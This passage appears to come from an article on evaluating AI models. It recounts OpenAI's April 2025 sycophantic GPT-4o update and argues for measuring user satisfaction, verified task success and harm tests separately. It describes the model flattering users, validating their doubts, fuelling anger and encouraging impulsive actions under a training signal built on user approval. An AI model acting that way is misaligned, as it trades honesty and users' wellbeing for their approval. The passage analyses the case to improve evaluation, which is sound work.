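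OpenAI had a more serious problem with real users' approval in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

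Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, began withdrawing it within days, and later said the release was "the wrong call".

The offline evaluations and the users' reactions both favoured the update, so correcting the offline scores with more user ratings would not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. It has since said it will block a launch over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Its account is an early assessment without published figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

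Satisfaction still matters despite these cases. A check of the final database gives the same result whether a user cancelled an appointment on the first attempt or after five frustrating ones. The second user has a legitimate complaint and may stop using the assistant. Chats about an emotional experience may have no task to check. *GAUGE* itself describes satisfaction and task completion as complementary and recommends testing both before a release.

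It also matters when users are asked how satisfied they are. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking some users again a week later would let them take account of a wrong order or bad advice, although users who enjoyed being flattered might still be satisfied.

Developers should report satisfaction, verified task success and the results of tests for known harms separately. In a combined score, a gain in satisfaction could hide a rise in failed tasks. If a new version pleases users more but completes fewer of their requests, someone should read a sample of its conversations before the company releases it.
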